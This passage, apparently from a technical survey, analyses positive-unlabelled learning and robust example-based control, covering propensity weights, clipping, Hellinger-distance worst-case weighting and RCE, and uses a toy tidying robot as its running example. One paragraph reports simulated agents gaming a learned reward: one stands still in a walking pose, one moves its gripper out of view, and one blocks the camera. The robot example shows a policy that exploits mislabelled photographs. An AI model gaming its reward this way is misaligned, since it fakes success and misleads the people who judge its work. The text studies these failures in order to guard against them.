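A class prior that is correct for the whole pool can be wrong for the unlabelled data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 methods and noticed that researchers often take the labelled successes out of the same pool that supplies the unlabelled data. If half of a pool are successes and half of those get labels, successes make up only a third of what remains. The methods that assume an untouched pool got worse as the number of labels rose, even though each extra label adds information. Putting the labelled successes back into the pool when computing $\mathbb{E}_U[L_0]$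 fixes this. On one image-sorting task, it raised the accuracy of the uncorrected risk formula from 80.2% to 85.9%. No method was best on every dataset, and some of the early, simple ones did well. They also found that the settings for many methods had been chosen using labelled negatives, which the methods are supposed to do without.

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, proved how much an unknown class prior can increase error. Their argument applies to the closed toy chest, which looks the same whether or not the toys are inside. Suppose the toys are inside either 10% of the time or 90% of the time. In both cases, the labelled successes and the unlabelled states are all pictures of a closed chest, so a learner cannot tell which case it is in. The best fixed guess is wrong 10% of the time, but the learner may pick the other guess and be wrong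 90% of the time. In general, no method can guarantee an error below the best achievable error multiplied by $\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)/\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$.

Even a rough estimate of the class prior helps a great deal. If the true value is 0.2, the bound guarantees that, given enough data, the error is within 1.5 times the best achievable for an estimate of 0.25, and within twice the best for an estimate of 0.15. If one of the candidate classifiers is perfect, the learner does not need the class prior. It can choose, from the classifiers that accept every labelled success, the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled states. But under this rule, a single failure wrongly labelled as a success forces the learner to accept that failure.

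### Agents trained this way

Xu and Denil tested the corrected risk on three simulated tasks: walking, lifting a banana-shaped object and stacking one cube on another. The classifier saw camera images and had 50 expert demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. All the methods learned to walk nearly as well as the expert. In the lifting task, plain GAIL failed, but GAIL learned when its training images were heavily distorted, which makes memorising harder. The positive-unlabelled version learned faster still and came close to the expert. In the stacking task, the positive-unlabelled version beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not match the expert. It also did better when the background objects in the demonstrations had different shapes from those in the agent's scene. A GAIL classifier can use that difference to reject everything the agent does.

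They also used the method to decide where to trust a reward model trained on states with known rewards. The classifier was trained with those states as positives and the agent's own states as unlabelled data, and the agent received no reward in states the classifier rejected. Without this filter, the walking agent struck a walking pose and stood still, the lifting agent moved its gripper out of the camera's view and then dropped the object, and the stacking agent blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The filter removed much of the undeserved reward because these situations were unlike anything in the reward model's training set. It does not protect against wrong rewards within that set, because it treats every state there as reliable.

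*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied the correction to fixed recordings in a method called ORIL. The data held 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four block-handling tasks, about a quarter of them successful. Each successful episode had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration, so about 15 of every 16 stayed in the unlabelled data. The table gives the average reward per episode for two of the tasks. Each episode has 400 steps, and a step earns 1 if the task is solved at that moment.

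| Reward used for training | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, unlabelled states as failures | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, positive-unlabelled correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

Simply learning a reward helped much more than the correction did on the sliding task, and about as much on the stacking task. Żołna and colleagues explain that a classifier that had completely memorised its training data would give 0 to everything unlabelled. They also tried another remedy, which stops the classifier from telling demonstrations apart by their first ten images, taken before anything relevant happens. It scored 224 on the sliding task but only 178 on stacking. When they doubled the unlabelled data by adding poor episodes, the corrected method's score fell by 27% on one of four other tasks, by 13% on another, and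 not at all on the remaining two.

These results are more informative about missing labels than about wrong ones. Żołna and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the successful episodes, which made the central assumption true. Their labels did contain some false positives, because they counted an episode as successful if the task was solved for at least half its steps, and the method labelled every state in it as positive.

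*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) later applied the same idea to choosing training data for agents that learn to reach many different goals from fixed recordings. Pairing recorded states with random goals produces many pairs in which the agent cannot reach the goal, and these pairs harm learning. The paper used pairs of states from the same recording as positives, since the later state is certainly reachable from the earlier one, and random pairs as unlabelled data. A classifier with the non-negative correction then identified promising pairs, and training used those more often. Performance rose by nearly 50% on one task with a robotic hand.

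*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for small language models that uses a larger model's answer to each question as the positive example. The small model writes several answers of its own and scores them using the larger model's answer as a reference. Its answers count as unlabelled because some may be as good as the larger model's. The method keeps the division into positive and unlabelled data but uses neither a class prior nor the risk formula. It needs only one answer per question from the larger model, instead of a judgement on every attempt, but it does not check whether that answer is right.

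Yang and Pajarinen's positive examples are always correct, but they are not a random sample. They never include a goal that the agent could reach only by combining parts of two recordings. Most human labels are uneven in a similar way, so the risk formula gives too much weight to the kinds of success that are easy to label.

### Weights for uneven labels

The remedy is to count a labelled success more heavily the less likely it was to get its label. Let $y=1$ mean that a state is truly a success and $z=1$ that it carries a label. The labelling propensity is

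$$e(x) = \Pr(z=1 \mid y=1, x),$$

where the letter $e$ no longer stands for the success event of the earlier formulas. Survey statisticians have long corrected uneven samples by dividing each observation by its chance of inclusion. That does not work directly here, because failures have no chance of a success label, and no weight can make up for examples that never appear. Bekker and colleagues solved this by letting each labelled success stand in for the missing ones of its kind and also correct the count of failures.

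Suppose successes of one kind are labelled with probability $e = 0.2$. For each labelled success there are then, on average, four unlabelled ones. A learner that treats all unlabelled states as failures counts those four wrongly. It can correct the total by counting the labelled success 5 times as a positive and $-4$ times as a negative. The labelled state then contributes $5L_1 - 4L_0$ and the four unlabelled ones contribute $4L_0$, so the sum is $5L_1$, the same as for five correctly labelled successes.

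For any propensity, the weights are $1/e$ as a positive and $1 - 1/e$ as a negative. The expected contribution of a true success is

$$e\left[\frac{1}{e}L_1 + \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)L_0\right] + (1-e)L_0 = L_1,$$

because the terms with $L_0$ cancel. A failure never gets a label, so it contributes $L_0$. On average, the weighted loss therefore equals the loss with complete and correct labels. If $e$ has the same value for every success, the weights reduce to the positive-unlabelled risk, with the labelled successes counted as part of the pool.

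The weights remove the bias, but uneven labelling still slows learning. Mansouri and Ben-David showed this for the case where a perfect classifier exists. If some kind of success is ten times rarer among the labelled examples than among all successes, the learner may need roughly ten times as many labelled examples.

A wrong propensity brings back the bias. With an estimate $\hat e$, a true success counts on average as $e/\hat e$ successes. If the true value is 0.2, an estimate of 0.4 makes it count as half a success and an estimate of 0.1 makes it count as two. An overestimate can at worst make a success count for almost nothing, but an underestimate can inflate its count without limit. Bekker and colleagues note that underestimates lead to a classifier that overestimates how common successes are.

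### Why the data do not show the propensity

The data show how often states of each kind carry a label, and this rate is a product:

$$\Pr(z=1 \mid x) = e(x)\,\Pr(y=1 \mid x).$$

Suppose 10% of the states of some kind have labels. Perhaps all these states are successes and people label one in ten, or perhaps only one in ten is a success and people label every success. More data of the same sort would give a more precise estimate of the 10% but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, point out that setting the propensity to 1 everywhere and treating every unlabelled state as a failure always fits the data perfectly, even though this is the assumption the method is supposed to replace.

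Sometimes the propensity is known from outside the data, as when a hospital's protocol determines which patients get a test. Otherwise the learner needs further assumptions. Bekker and Davis assume that the propensity depends only on certain known features, perhaps because the person who chose the examples could not see the others. The learner can then group the data by those features, and the propensity is constant within each group.

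Each group still has one unknown number, its propensity. Finding it requires some states in the group that are certain to be successes, because the fraction of those states that are labelled is the propensity. Bekker and Davis give the example of a classifier for commercial web pages. Any page with a "buy" button is commercial, so if 30% of the pages with that button are labelled, the propensity in that group is 0.3.

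In practice there may be too many groups, or the features may vary continuously. Bekker and colleagues therefore train two models together, one for the success probability and one for the propensity. If the current estimates for an unlabelled state are $q$ and $e$, the probability that it is a success despite having no label is

$$\frac{q(1-e)}{1-qe}.$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $e = 0.2$, this is 0.44, slightly below 0.5 because a success might have got a label. The method retrains both models with these probabilities and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

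Bekker and colleagues tested their method on eight datasets, to which they added artificial features that set each positive's chance of a label between 0.2 and 0.8. The method almost always beat methods that assume a constant propensity, and on seven of the eight datasets its propensity estimates had a mean squared error below 0.1. Treating everything unlabelled as negative also sometimes beat the constant-propensity methods, which can accept the wrong cases to reach the expected number of positives. But they specified which features controlled the labelling, and a robot's owner rarely knows this about a pile of photographs. When none of these assumptions is believable, one alternative is to let an imagined adversary choose the weights.

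*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the propensity with a neural network. Without a constraint, such a network tends to output 1 for every labelled example and 0 for every unlabelled one, so PUe adds a penalty that keeps the sum of the outputs close to the number of labels. In a test on pictures of vehicles, one of four kinds of vehicle had 72% of the labels and another had 3%. Adding the weights to an existing method, Dist-PU, raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 87.0%. When the labels were spread evenly, the weights made almost no difference. A 2023 version of PUe did less well in the 17-method comparison by Wang and Wu's group, where every positive had the same chance of being labelled. On one image task it reached 77.9%, compared with 80.2% for the uncorrected risk formula.

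### What the weights do to a wrong label

The derivation of the weights assumes that every label is right. Suppose instead that a failure with features $x$ gets a success label with probability $f(x)$. Its expected contribution becomes

$$f\left[\frac{1}{e}L_1 + \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)L_0\right] + (1-f)L_0 = \frac{f}{e}\,L_1 + \left(1-\frac{f}{e}\right)L_0.$$

The failure now counts as $f/e$ of a success. If people mislabel 1% of failures and the propensity is 0.2, each failure counts as 5% of a success. If the propensity is 0.01, each failure counts as a full success, so the learner has no incentive to avoid failure.

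Estimating the propensity from the same labels can give wrong labels large weights. Suppose one kind of state never solves the task but is mistakenly labelled a success 1% of the time, while another always solves it but is labelled only 1% of the time. Both are labelled at the same rate, so a learner that assumes success labels are correct may treat the first kind as the second and give each wrong label a weight of 100.

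Even without weights, a small error rate can make many of the success examples wrong when successes are rare. Suppose a robot's recording contains 1,000 states, of which 20 are true successes. Someone labels all 20 correctly but also labels 1% of the 980 failures as successes. This adds about ten false positives, which make up about a third of all positives. If the same person labels only one in five of the true successes, there are four correct positives and about ten false ones, so 71% are false. In a recording with 500 successes, all of them labelled, the same error rate would make only 1% of the positives false. Judging the quality of the examples therefore requires knowing how common successes are, even when 99% of failures are labelled correctly.

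The tidying robot's examples can be uneven because its owner used some places more often, even if every tidy room was equally likely to be photographed. Inverse-frequency weighting then uses the same calculation as for recordings A and B, but with data on how often rooms look each way instead of the recording.

The division works well when all the photographs are right. Suppose the ten sofa photographs are left out, and the owner used the high shelf three times as often as the low one, taking 75 photographs of the high shelf and 25 of the low one. Without the division, the high shelf scores $0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.30$ and the low shelf scores $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$, so the robot chooses the high shelf. Dividing by how often the owner used each shelf changes the scores to 0.4 for the high shelf and 0.8 for the low one, so the robot correctly chooses the low shelf.

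The next table uses the original 100 photographs again. The first set of scores is for data in which all three outcomes are equally common. Weighting by inverse frequency would multiply all of these scores by 3, so the table leaves that factor out. The second set is for data in which rooms with toys under the sofa are rare.

| Where the toys are | Share of photographs | Time a devoted policy spends there | Score with equal data | Share of uneven data | Score with uneven data |
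|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shelf | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| High shelf | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Under the sofa | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 |

With equal data, the low shelf scores highest despite the wrong photographs. When the data are uneven, the sofa scores much higher, as it did with recording B, and each sofa photograph counts ten times as much as a photograph of the low shelf. Four sofa photographs would have been enough to change the robot's choice. The weighting corrects for uneven sampling among the real successes, but it increases the effect of wrong labels on rare outcomes. A positive-unlabelled classifier has the same weakness, since its ideal output $\alpha\,p_P(x)/p_U(x)$ contains the same division. Further practice would gradually lower the sofa's weight, as it does in RCE, but the weight doesn't change if the recording is fixed.

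### Large weights and clipping

Large weights cause trouble even when every label is right, because the result then depends on a few examples. The contribution of one true success to the weighted loss has a variance of

$$\frac{1-e}{e}\,(L_1-L_0)^2.$$

The factor in front is 4 when the propensity is 0.2 and 99 when it is 0.01. If 99 labelled successes have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, that one example makes up about half of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. By this formula, the hundred examples contain about as much information as four equally weighted ones.

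Wang and Chen's group divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. If every estimated propensity is half of the true one, all the weights double and the division cancels the error. On a task with handwritten digits, leaving this step out lowered the accuracy from 92.5% to 91.0%. But the division does not change the relative sizes of the weights, so a single example can still dominate. When the group gave one kind of vehicle 86% of the labels, the gain over Dist-PU shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 1.4. They attribute such losses to kinds with so few labels that their propensities are close to 0.

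The usual remedy for large weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above some maximum with that maximum. Clipping reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. For example, a success with a propensity of 0.02 should have a weight of 50. If the maximum is 10, it counts on average as only a fifth of a success.

Clipping also limits the damage from wrong labels. Suppose the tidying robot never divides by a data share smaller than 0.20. The score for the sofa falls from 2.00 to 0.50, the scores for the shelves stay the same, and the low shelf again scores highest. But suppose the ten photographs had instead shown toys in a cupboard, which the owner does consider tidy, and the robot could put toys there as easily as it pushes them under the sofa. The cupboard would be the best choice, but clipping would make the robot reject it. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no maximum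 weight can rule out the sofa and still allow the cupboard.

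## Worst-case weighting when it is unknown how the examples were gathered

Every weight in the previous section depends on how often the user visited a kind of state or how likely people were to label it, and the examples contain neither number. Eysenbach and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need these numbers, called *robust example-based control*. The agent assumes that an imaginary adversary picks the user's visiting frequencies to make the agent's policy look as bad as possible, and it searches for the policy that does best under those worst-case frequencies. They expected this to make an agent robust both to ignorance of the user's abilities and to "mislabeled success examples". The method does hedge against ignorance of the user, but it protects much less against wrong labels, because the adversary can change only the assumed visiting frequencies and every example is still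 treated as correct.

### An adversary who picks the user's visits

Write $p_*(s)$ for the share of the success examples that show state $s$ (earlier formulas wrote it as $p_U(s \mid e=1)$), and $\rho$ for the user's overall success rate, $p_U(e=1)$. Bayes' rule then gives a state's success probability as

$$\hat p(e=1 \mid s) = \rho\,\frac{p_*(s)}{p_U(s)}.$$

The agent can read $p_*$ off the examples, but it has no information about $p_U$, the user's visits. Each possible $p_U$ gives a different hypothesis about how well each state solves the task. Together these hypotheses form the *uncertainty set*, from which the adversary may choose. The agent's problem is

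$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p_U}\ \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\rho\,\frac{p_*(s)}{p_U(s)}.$$

The adversary makes a state look bad by supposing that the user visited it often. For example, 45 successes with toys on the low shelf are few if the owner saw toys there constantly. The adversary can't do this to every state at once, because the visit frequencies must add up to one. The success rate $\rho$ stays fixed, because an adversary that could also choose $\rho$ would set it to zero, and all policies would look equally worthless.

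### Solving for the worst frequencies

Fix the agent's policy, so that only the adversary still has a choice to make. It wants to minimise $\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,p_*(s)/p_U(s)$, with frequencies that sum to one. The standard technique adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\sum_s \frac{d_\pi(s)\,p_*(s)}{p_U(s)} + \lambda\Big(\sum_s p_U(s) - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_U(s)$ to zero gives

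$$-\frac{d_\pi(s)\,p_*(s)}{p_U(s)^2} + \lambda = 0,$$

so $p_U(s)$ is proportional to the square root of $d_\pi(s)\,p_*(s)$. The constraint settles the constant:

$$p_U(s) = \frac{\sqrt{d_\pi(s)\,p_*(s)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s \sqrt{d_\pi(s)\,p_*(s)}.$$

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. The square root reflects diminishing returns. Doubling the user's supposed visits to a state halves what the agent earns there, but doubling them again removes only another quarter of the original amount, so eventually the adversary does better by adding visits elsewhere.

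Putting the worst frequencies back into Bayes' rule gives the success probability that the agent has to reckon with,

$$\hat p(e=1 \mid s) = \rho\,Z\,\sqrt{\frac{p_*(s)}{d_\pi(s)}},$$

and the value of the policy comes out as $\rho Z^2$. For a given $Z$, a state that the agent visits four times as often looks half as good.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe the adversary as giving each success example a weight of $1/p_U(s)$. This is inverse-frequency weighting again, but nobody has measured the frequencies. The weight is low for examples the policy visits often and high for those it rarely visits, so the agent does best by reaching many of the examples, not just the easiest ones.

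### The squared Hellinger distance

The quantity $Z$ measures how much the agent's occupancy overlaps with the distribution of the examples. It is 1 when the two are identical and 0 when they have no state in common. Statisticians usually express the same thing as a distance. The *squared Hellinger distance* between distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$H^2(p,q) = \sum_s \big(\sqrt{p(s)} - \sqrt{q(s)}\big)^2,$$

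which runs from 0 to 2. Multiplying out the square gives $\sum p + \sum q - 2\sum\sqrt{pq}$, and since each distribution sums to one, $H^2 = 2 - 2Z$ for the agent's occupancy and the examples. The worst-case value of a policy is therefore

$$\rho\,\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}H^2(p_*, d_\pi)\Big)^2.$$

The best policy is the one whose occupancy comes closest to the examples in this distance.

The lemma that Eysenbach and colleagues published gives a different value, $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}H^2$, and the preprint has the same formula. Their proof reaches the square of this expression multiplied by the success rate, $p(e=1)$, then drops the square and the success rate because neither affects which policy is best. The lemma therefore picks the right policy but overstates what that policy guarantees. With $H^2 = 1$ and a user who succeeds half the time, the lemma gives 0.5, while the full expression in the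 proof gives 0.125.

Ma and colleagues also aimed to match the examples in their offline method, and they measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's occupancy from the examples. That divergence is infinite if the agent spends any time in a state that no example shows, and a robot tidying a room can hardly avoid states where the room is still messy. The Hellinger distance stays finite, so it can still compare policies that pass through such states on the way to the goal.

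### What the tidying robot does

No photograph shows a messy room, so messy rooms add nothing to $Z$. If the robot divides its sessions among the outcomes with probabilities $w_L$, $w_H$ and $w_S$, the overlap is

$$Z = \sqrt{0.45 \times 0.8\,w_L} + \sqrt{0.45 \times 0.4\,w_H} + \sqrt{0.10 \times 1.0\,w_S} = \sqrt{0.36\,w_L} + \sqrt{0.18\,w_H} + \sqrt{0.10\,w_S}.$$

This sum is largest when the three probabilities are in the proportions 0.36 to 0.18 to 0.10. The robot should therefore divide its effort among the outcomes in proportion to example frequency times reachability, where reachability is the share of time that a policy devoted to an outcome spends in it. The same three numbers were the robot's scores in the previous section, when all outcomes were equally common in the data, but there the robot gave all its effort to the outcome with the highest score.

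| Where the toys are | Share of effort | Share of time in this outcome | Worst-case visits by the owner | Implied success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shelf | 56% | 0.45 | 0.56 | $0.8\rho$ |
| High shelf | 28% | 0.11 | 0.28 | $1.6\rho$ |
| Under the sofa | 16% | 0.16 | 0.16 | $0.64\rho$ |

The overlap is $Z = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$, so the game is worth $0.64\rho$ to the robot. Neither side can improve on this. Against these success probabilities, a session on the low shelf earns $0.8 \times 0.8\rho$, one on the high shelf earns $0.4 \times 1.6\rho$, and one on the sofa earns $1.0 \times 0.64\rho$. All three equal $0.64\rho$, so the robot gains nothing by changing its mix. If it used only the low shelf, the adversary would move all the owner's visits there and the value would fall to $0.36\rho$.

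This hedge is useful when the user's abilities are unknown. Suppose the owner accepted only one low-shelf room in ten as tidy but accepted every high-shelf room, and took 45 photographs of each kind because low-shelf rooms were ten times as common. A robot that used only the low shelf would succeed 8% of the time. The mixed policy would succeed about 16% of the time, even if the robot had learned nothing about the owner.

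### Success probabilities above one

The high shelf's implied success probability is $1.6\rho$. If the owner's success rate is above 0.625, this number is greater than one, which is impossible for a probability. The proof by Eysenbach and colleagues requires the visiting frequencies to add up to one but does not require the success probabilities to stay below it. The missing condition is

$$p_U(s) \geq \rho\,p_*(s),$$

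meaning that the user visited each state at least as often as they succeeded in it. A robot devoted to the low shelf shows what goes wrong without this condition. The adversary's best answer is that the owner never saw toys on the high shelf, although the owner took 45 photographs of exactly that.

If the owner succeeds less than 62.5% of the time, the worst frequencies in the table already satisfy the condition, so the solution stays the same. Above that rate, the best policy changes. If the owner succeeds 80% of the time, for example, a session devoted to the high shelf is worth at most 0.4, because a high-shelf room can't be better than a certain success. Dividing effort between the other two outcomes can guarantee 0.575, so the robot drops the high shelf and gives 78% of its effort to the low shelf and 22% to the sofa. If the owner succeeds more than about 98% of the time, every photographed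 outcome must be close to a certain success, so the robot chooses the easiest one and pushes toys under the sofa in every session.

Adding the condition therefore makes the wrong photographs more damaging the more competent the owner is. It also makes the best policy depend on $\rho$, which the agent doesn't know. Without the condition, the agent can ignore $\rho$ because it multiplies every policy's value equally.

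### What the adversary does with a wrong photograph

The owner's ten sofa photographs show failures, so the true success probability of a room with toys under the sofa is zero, but no hypothesis in the uncertainty set gives it that value. The probability is $0.10\rho/p_U$, which is at least $0.10\rho$ because $p_U$ cannot exceed one. It reaches that minimum if the owner spent every moment looking at such rooms. Likewise, the adversary can lower the success probability of any other state in the examples, but not to zero.

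This assumption is more explicit in other methods that learn from success examples. Ablett and colleagues, for instance, require the learned reward to score every success example at least as high as every state the agent has visited. For the tidying robot, that reward would score toys under the sofa at least as high as toys on the low shelf.

The worst-case weights also don't distinguish wrong examples from correct ones. They depend only on how often the policy visits a state and how often the state appears in the examples, so, like clipping, they apply the same rule to the sofa and the acceptable cupboard. In the robot's solution, the weight $1/p_U$ is 1.8 for a low-shelf photograph, 3.6 for a high-shelf one and 6.4 for a sofa one. Each wrong photograph counts about three and a half times as much as a photograph of the robot's best option, because sofa photographs are rare and the policy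 doesn't visit the sofa often.

Eysenbach and colleagues argue that a policy that tries to reach many of the success examples will still succeed if some of them turn out to be mislabelled. This holds for the robot, within limits, since 84% of its effort went to the shelves. The next table compares policies by the share of time the robot spends in rooms the owner would really call tidy. It includes the two policies that recursive classification of examples (RCE) chose from the fixed recordings A and B.

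| Policy | Time in truly tidy rooms |
|---|---|
| Low shelf only | 0.80 |
| Worst-case mix, sofa photographs removed | 0.67 |
| Worst-case mix, all 100 photographs | 0.56 |
| High shelf only (RCE, recording A) | 0.40 |
| Sofa only (RCE, recording B) | 0 |

The worst-case policy avoids the complete failure that recording B produced, and it does better than the policy from recording A. It falls 0.24 short of the best policy. A little over half of that loss comes from spreading effort across both shelves when one is easier, and the robot would lose that much even if every photograph were right. The rest comes from effort spent on the wrong examples.

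The loss grows when the real task is hard. Suppose both shelves were so awkward that a policy devoted to either one could keep toys on it only a tenth of the time. The robot would then put 53% of its effort into matching the ten sofa photographs and spend less than 5% of its time in tidy rooms. A wrong example that is easy to reach is also an exploitable error, so worst-case weighting protects least against the errors that do the most harm.

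To handle wrong labels, an uncertainty set would have to include the possibility that some examples are failures. The designer could let the adversary remove any ten photographs. A robot focused only on the sofa could then be left with no photographs supporting it, while one focused only on the low shelf would still have at least 35. But someone would have to decide how many photographs the adversary may remove.

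### Why Hellinger distance resists outliers in statistics

There is reason to expect more from the Hellinger distance than this, because statisticians have used it since the 1970s to fit models to data that contain errors. *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models* (Beran, 1977) introduced the method for families of distributions with a few adjustable parameters, such as the bell curve with its centre and width. The statistician estimates the density of the data, then picks the member of the family closest to that estimate in Hellinger distance. Beran showed that with large samples this is as accurate as any method when the family contains the true distribution, and that it stays robust when the true distribution lies slightly outside the family.

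Basu and Lindsay (1994), in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models*, explain how one method can do both. At each point, compare the density of the data $f$ with the density $m$ that the model predicts, and call $\delta = (f-m)/m$ the residual. Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a model, reacts to the residual in full. Minimum-Hellinger fitting reacts to

$$A(\delta) = 2\big(\sqrt{1+\delta} - 1\big).$$

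When the residual $\delta$ is small, $A(\delta)$ is almost equal to it, which is why the method loses so little accuracy on clean data. When $\delta$ is large, $A(\delta)$ is much smaller, so the method gives less weight to observations that are very improbable under the model. For example, where the data are a hundred times as dense as the model predicts, $\delta$ is 99 but $A(\delta)$ is only 18.

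They tested this on 50 samples of 50 numbers each, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, with five numbers in each sample replaced by the value 3. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre, which here is the average, was 0.31. The minimum-Hellinger estimate ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, depending on how much they smoothed the data. Then they moved the five wrong values further out. The average keeps shifting as the wrong values move, but once they reached 7, the minimum-Hellinger estimate was practically the same as with clean data. A value of 3 is a plausible draw from a bell curve whose centre has moved a little, whereas no bell curve that fits the other 45 numbers also produces a cluster at 7. Lindsay (1994), in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, proved a 50% breakdown result for methods of this type, which roughly means that bad data cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far until they make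 up half of the sample.

This resistance holds under inverse-frequency weights, which can otherwise greatly increase the influence of outliers. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2025), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimators for Complex Survey Designs*, studied surveys that give more weight to people who are less likely to be sampled. In a US health survey, one respondent with a weight in the top 1% reported drinking 44.2 litres of water a day. Fitting a standard curve by maximum likelihood gave an average consumption of 1.45 litres, while minimum-Hellinger fitting gave 1.32. A weighted average that assumed no particular curve gave 1.26. In simulations, the minimum-Hellinger estimate withstood up to 30% contamination when the errors fell mostly on heavily weighted observations. Its bias stayed bounded up to almost 50% contamination when the errors fell at random.

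### When a policy cannot fit the wrong examples

In robust example-based control, the success examples correspond to the data and the agent's possible policies to the family of curves. A bell curve has only one hump, so it leaves out the cluster at 7. The tidying robot, however, can mix any policies it can carry out, so it can always add a little time under the sofa to whatever else it does, as if the statistician could add a second hump to the curve. When the family is flexible enough to fit all the examples, the closest distribution includes the errors.

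The robot does ignore wrong examples that it can't reproduce, but these errors are fairly harmless to begin with. Suppose the ten wrong photographs had shown toys balanced on a curtain rail, an outcome that even a policy dedicated to it could maintain only 1% of the time. Effort is proportional to example frequency times reachability, so the robot would spend about 0.2% of its effort on the curtain rail. It would spend none on photographs from a different house, with furniture it will never encounter.

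Restricting the robot's choices can also produce the statistical kind of robustness. If the robot had to choose one outcome and keep to it in every session, the overlap would be $\sqrt{0.36}$ for the low shelf, $\sqrt{0.18}$ for the high shelf and $\sqrt{0.10}$ for the sofa, so it would choose the low shelf. It would keep choosing the low shelf until wrong photographs made up about 29% of the collection, assuming that the rest still divided evenly between the shelves. Designers seldom impose such a rule, and a robot that must match the bulk of its examples with one behaviour also discards correct but unusual examples. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar note that an outlier in a survey may be a legitimate value.

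Even when the statistical guarantees hold, they limit a distance between distributions, which doesn't measure the owner's satisfaction. *Rho-estimators revisited* (2016) studies another kind of estimator, whose robustness is measured in Hellinger distance. The bound on its error includes a term for how far the truth lies from the model, and a small amount of contamination increases that term only slightly. The sofa photographs hardly matter by this standard, because they change the distribution of photographs by a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.10, out of a maximum of 2. But a robot that reproduced the contaminated photographs exactly would be that close to the clean ones and would still leave toys under the sofa a tenth of the time. Whether this is tolerable depends on how bad the wrong outcome is, which the distance doesn't measure.

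### From the objective to an algorithm

Computing the Hellinger distance requires the density of the examples and of the agent's states. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar note that their method is fast when each observation has only a few numbers. A camera image has thousands, and two photographs of the same tidy room are never identical, so an agent cannot estimate these densities by counting how often each state occurs.

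Eysenbach and colleagues argued that RCE already behaves much as the worst-case objective requires, provided the agent keeps collecting new data, because a success state then loses value as the agent visits it more. They did not try to optimise the objective directly.

Their evidence is a small experiment in which an agent moves around a flat area containing two clusters of success states, one nearer than the other. When RCE learned from a fixed set of data spread evenly over the area, the agent went straight to the nearer cluster. When it periodically collected new data with its current policy, the final policy visited both clusters. They compare this with the behavior they expect from the best worst-case policy, but show only the agent's paths and do not report how close the policy came to the optimum. Both clusters were real successes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one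 is wrongly labeled a success.

They also analysed an idealised version, *iterated RCE*, which alternates between running RCE on the current data and replacing the data with recordings of the new policy. A *fixed point* is a policy that another round would leave unchanged. Two lemmas give conditions under which the worst-case policy is a fixed point. One assumes that the agent can match the distribution of the examples exactly. The other assumes that, in every state, the agent's occupancy equals the example distribution multiplied by some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. Both distributions sum to one, so $c$ has to be 1 and the two assumptions are the same.

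If the agent visits states with the same frequencies as the success examples, RCE's reward, $p_*(s)/d_\pi(s)$, is 1 in every state it visits. No policy can then earn more than another, so the agent has no reason to change. Eysenbach and colleagues themselves call the result "quite weak". To match the examples, the agent would have to spend every moment in a solved state, which is impossible in most real tasks, and the lemmas do not show that the algorithm reaches this fixed point.

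When an exact match is impossible, iterated RCE and the worst-case game generally lead to different policies. RCE's reward is the derivative of $\sum_s p_*(s)\log d_\pi(s)$ with respect to the occupancy. Since the achievable occupancies form a convex set, any policy that RCE leaves unchanged maximises this sum. This is maximum likelihood, which minimum-Hellinger fitting was meant to improve on. The worst-case game's reward is instead proportional to $\sqrt{p_*(s)/d_\pi(s)}$.

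For the tidying robot, the fixed point of iterated RCE divides effort in exactly the same proportions as the photographs, with 45% for each shelf and 10% for the sofa. If the robot began with the worst-case mix, the next round of RCE would favour the high shelf. RCE's fixed point wastes less effort on the sofa than the worst-case policy, because its split does not depend on how easy each outcome is to reach. Even so, the robot spends slightly less time in tidy rooms under RCE's fixed point than under the worst-case policy, 0.54 against 0.56. With the curtain rail, RCE's fixed point wastes more effort than the worst-case policy, because it would still devote a tenth of the robot's effort to an outcome the robot almost never achieves, while the worst-case policy would devote almost none.

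### No test with deliberately wrong examples

The appendix by Eysenbach and colleagues does not test the claim about mislabelled examples. Such a test could have added failures to the 200 success states for each task and measured how much performance fell. The appendix's seven additional experiments varied factors such as the number of examples, the discount factor and how the method picks actions for the success examples. One experiment replaced the set of success examples every 100,000 training steps, which made no difference, but the replacements were also correct.

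Another experiment trained the classifier to output 0 on known failures, which were the states where each attempt began. Labelled failures could contradict a wrong success example, but all the success examples in this experiment were correct. Adding the failures left performance about the same on the hammering task and made it worse on the door task.

The closest thing to a test is RCE's failure with whole demonstrations, which consist mostly of false positives. The agent was collecting new data as it learned, the condition under which RCE was already supposed to be robust. The worst-case objective would not have helped, because a policy that matches the states in a demonstration spends most of its time, as the demonstrator did, in states where the task is still unsolved.

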